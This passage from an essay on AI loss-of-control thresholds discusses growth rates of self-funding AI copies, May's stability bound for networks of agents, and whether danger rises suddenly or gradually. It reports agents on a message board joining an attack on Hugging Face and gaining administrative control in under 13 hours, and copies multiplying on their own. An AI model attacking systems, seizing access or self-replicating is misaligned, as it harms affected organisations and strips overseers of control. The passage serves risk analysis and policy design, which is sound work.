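The growth condition for self-funding copies amounts to R being above 1. In that example, b was 0.05 and δ was 0.04, so R was 1.25. An investigator could estimate R by counting copies, without knowing how capable they are.

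Operators can also get a warning before R reaches 1, because outbreaks fade more slowly as R approaches 1. If copies last 25 days on average (δ = 1/25 per day), a burst of extra copies dies away at a rate of δ(1 − R). The number of extra copies then halves in about 35 days if R is 0.5 and about 173 days if R is 0.9. An operator who sees each outbreak last longer than the previous one has reason to act, even though every outbreak so far has died out.

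A second measure concerns stability. In 1972 the ecologist Robert May asked whether a large network of interacting species would settle down after a small disturbance. For agents, let S be their number, C the chance that any two affect each other directly, σ the typical strength of that effect, and d the rate at which an undisturbed agent returns to normal. If the effects are random and cancel out on average, the network settles when

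σ√(SC) < d

and otherwise a small disturbance grows. With σ = 0.1, C = 0.1 and d = 1, the limit is 1,000 agents. A trial with 100 agents would be comfortably stable, with 0.32 on the left-hand side. The same agents would become unstable in a group of 1,200, where it is 1.10. A test of any single agent would show nothing unusual in either case.

Copies of one model may violate May's assumption, because their effects on one another need not cancel out. If the effects all push in the same direction with average strength m, the group becomes unstable at roughly SCm = d. With m = 0.02 and the other values unchanged, this happens at about 500 agents. Such measures are hard to use mainly because σ, C and m are hard to estimate for agents that communicate in ordinary language, where one message can persuade an agent to abandon its task while a thousand others have no effect.

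### Whether danger rises suddenly or gradually

Any threshold implies that one level of ability differs meaningfully from the level just below it. Contucci, Kertész and Osabutey (2022) offer some theoretical support for sharp changes in *Human-AI ecosystem with abrupt changes as a function of the composition*. They model a population of people and AI agents that influence one another in pairs and in threes, such as two people and one agent. For some strengths of influence, an arbitrarily small change in the share of AI agents can tip the whole population into or out of a polarised state. The model shows that such jumps are possible, but not that any real population is close to one.

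Stix and colleagues write that loss of control may be a "creeping problem", in which nobody can say when it happened. A firm might let its agents approve small payments, then larger ones, then the accounts of other agents. Each decision would look reasonable when the firm made it, and tests of the agents would show no change because only their access had grown.

The two views are compatible if one describes agents and the other describes groups. Agents' ability has mostly grown over months, as it did on OpenAI's research tasks, but a group's behaviour can change much faster. The agents on OpenAI's message board rushed to join the attack on Hugging Face once one of them could read the company's files. Only the information available to them had changed, not their ability.

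If thresholds are sharp, a developer should find them, stay well below them, and commit in advance to stopping. It should also increase the number of connected agents in small steps, because reducing the number again may not reverse a sudden change in behavior. For example, when a committed minority has converted a whole population to a new convention, the convention can survive after the minority has gone. But if the developer misjudges where a threshold is, this policy may falsely reassure staff when they should be worried.

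If danger rises gradually, safeguards should become stricter in many small steps. For this reason, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, regrets that OpenAI dropped its two lowest levels, Low and Medium. Those levels had few practical consequences, but they let people compare models before any of them became dangerous. Anthropic likewise suggests that it may make sense to add earlier thresholds for automated research, with lighter requirements. But under a graded policy, no single step seems important enough to justify stopping, especially for a company whose competitors are moving ahead.

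Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has required a safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research to employee use, and again before public release. Reviewers judge whether the protections are enough for the model's abilities and access. They don't need to know exactly where a threshold lies, which suits the gradual view. But a firm refusal depends on their judgement and on the company's willingness to accept it. OpenAI has held back at least one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

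The right policy also depends on how quickly events move after a group crosses a threshold. The self-funding copies in the earlier example would take about 69 days to double, so defenders could notice them and respond. The agents that attacked Hugging Face turned a foothold into administrative control in under 13 hours. That would have left people little time to choose a response, so limits on what the agents could reach had to be in place beforehand.
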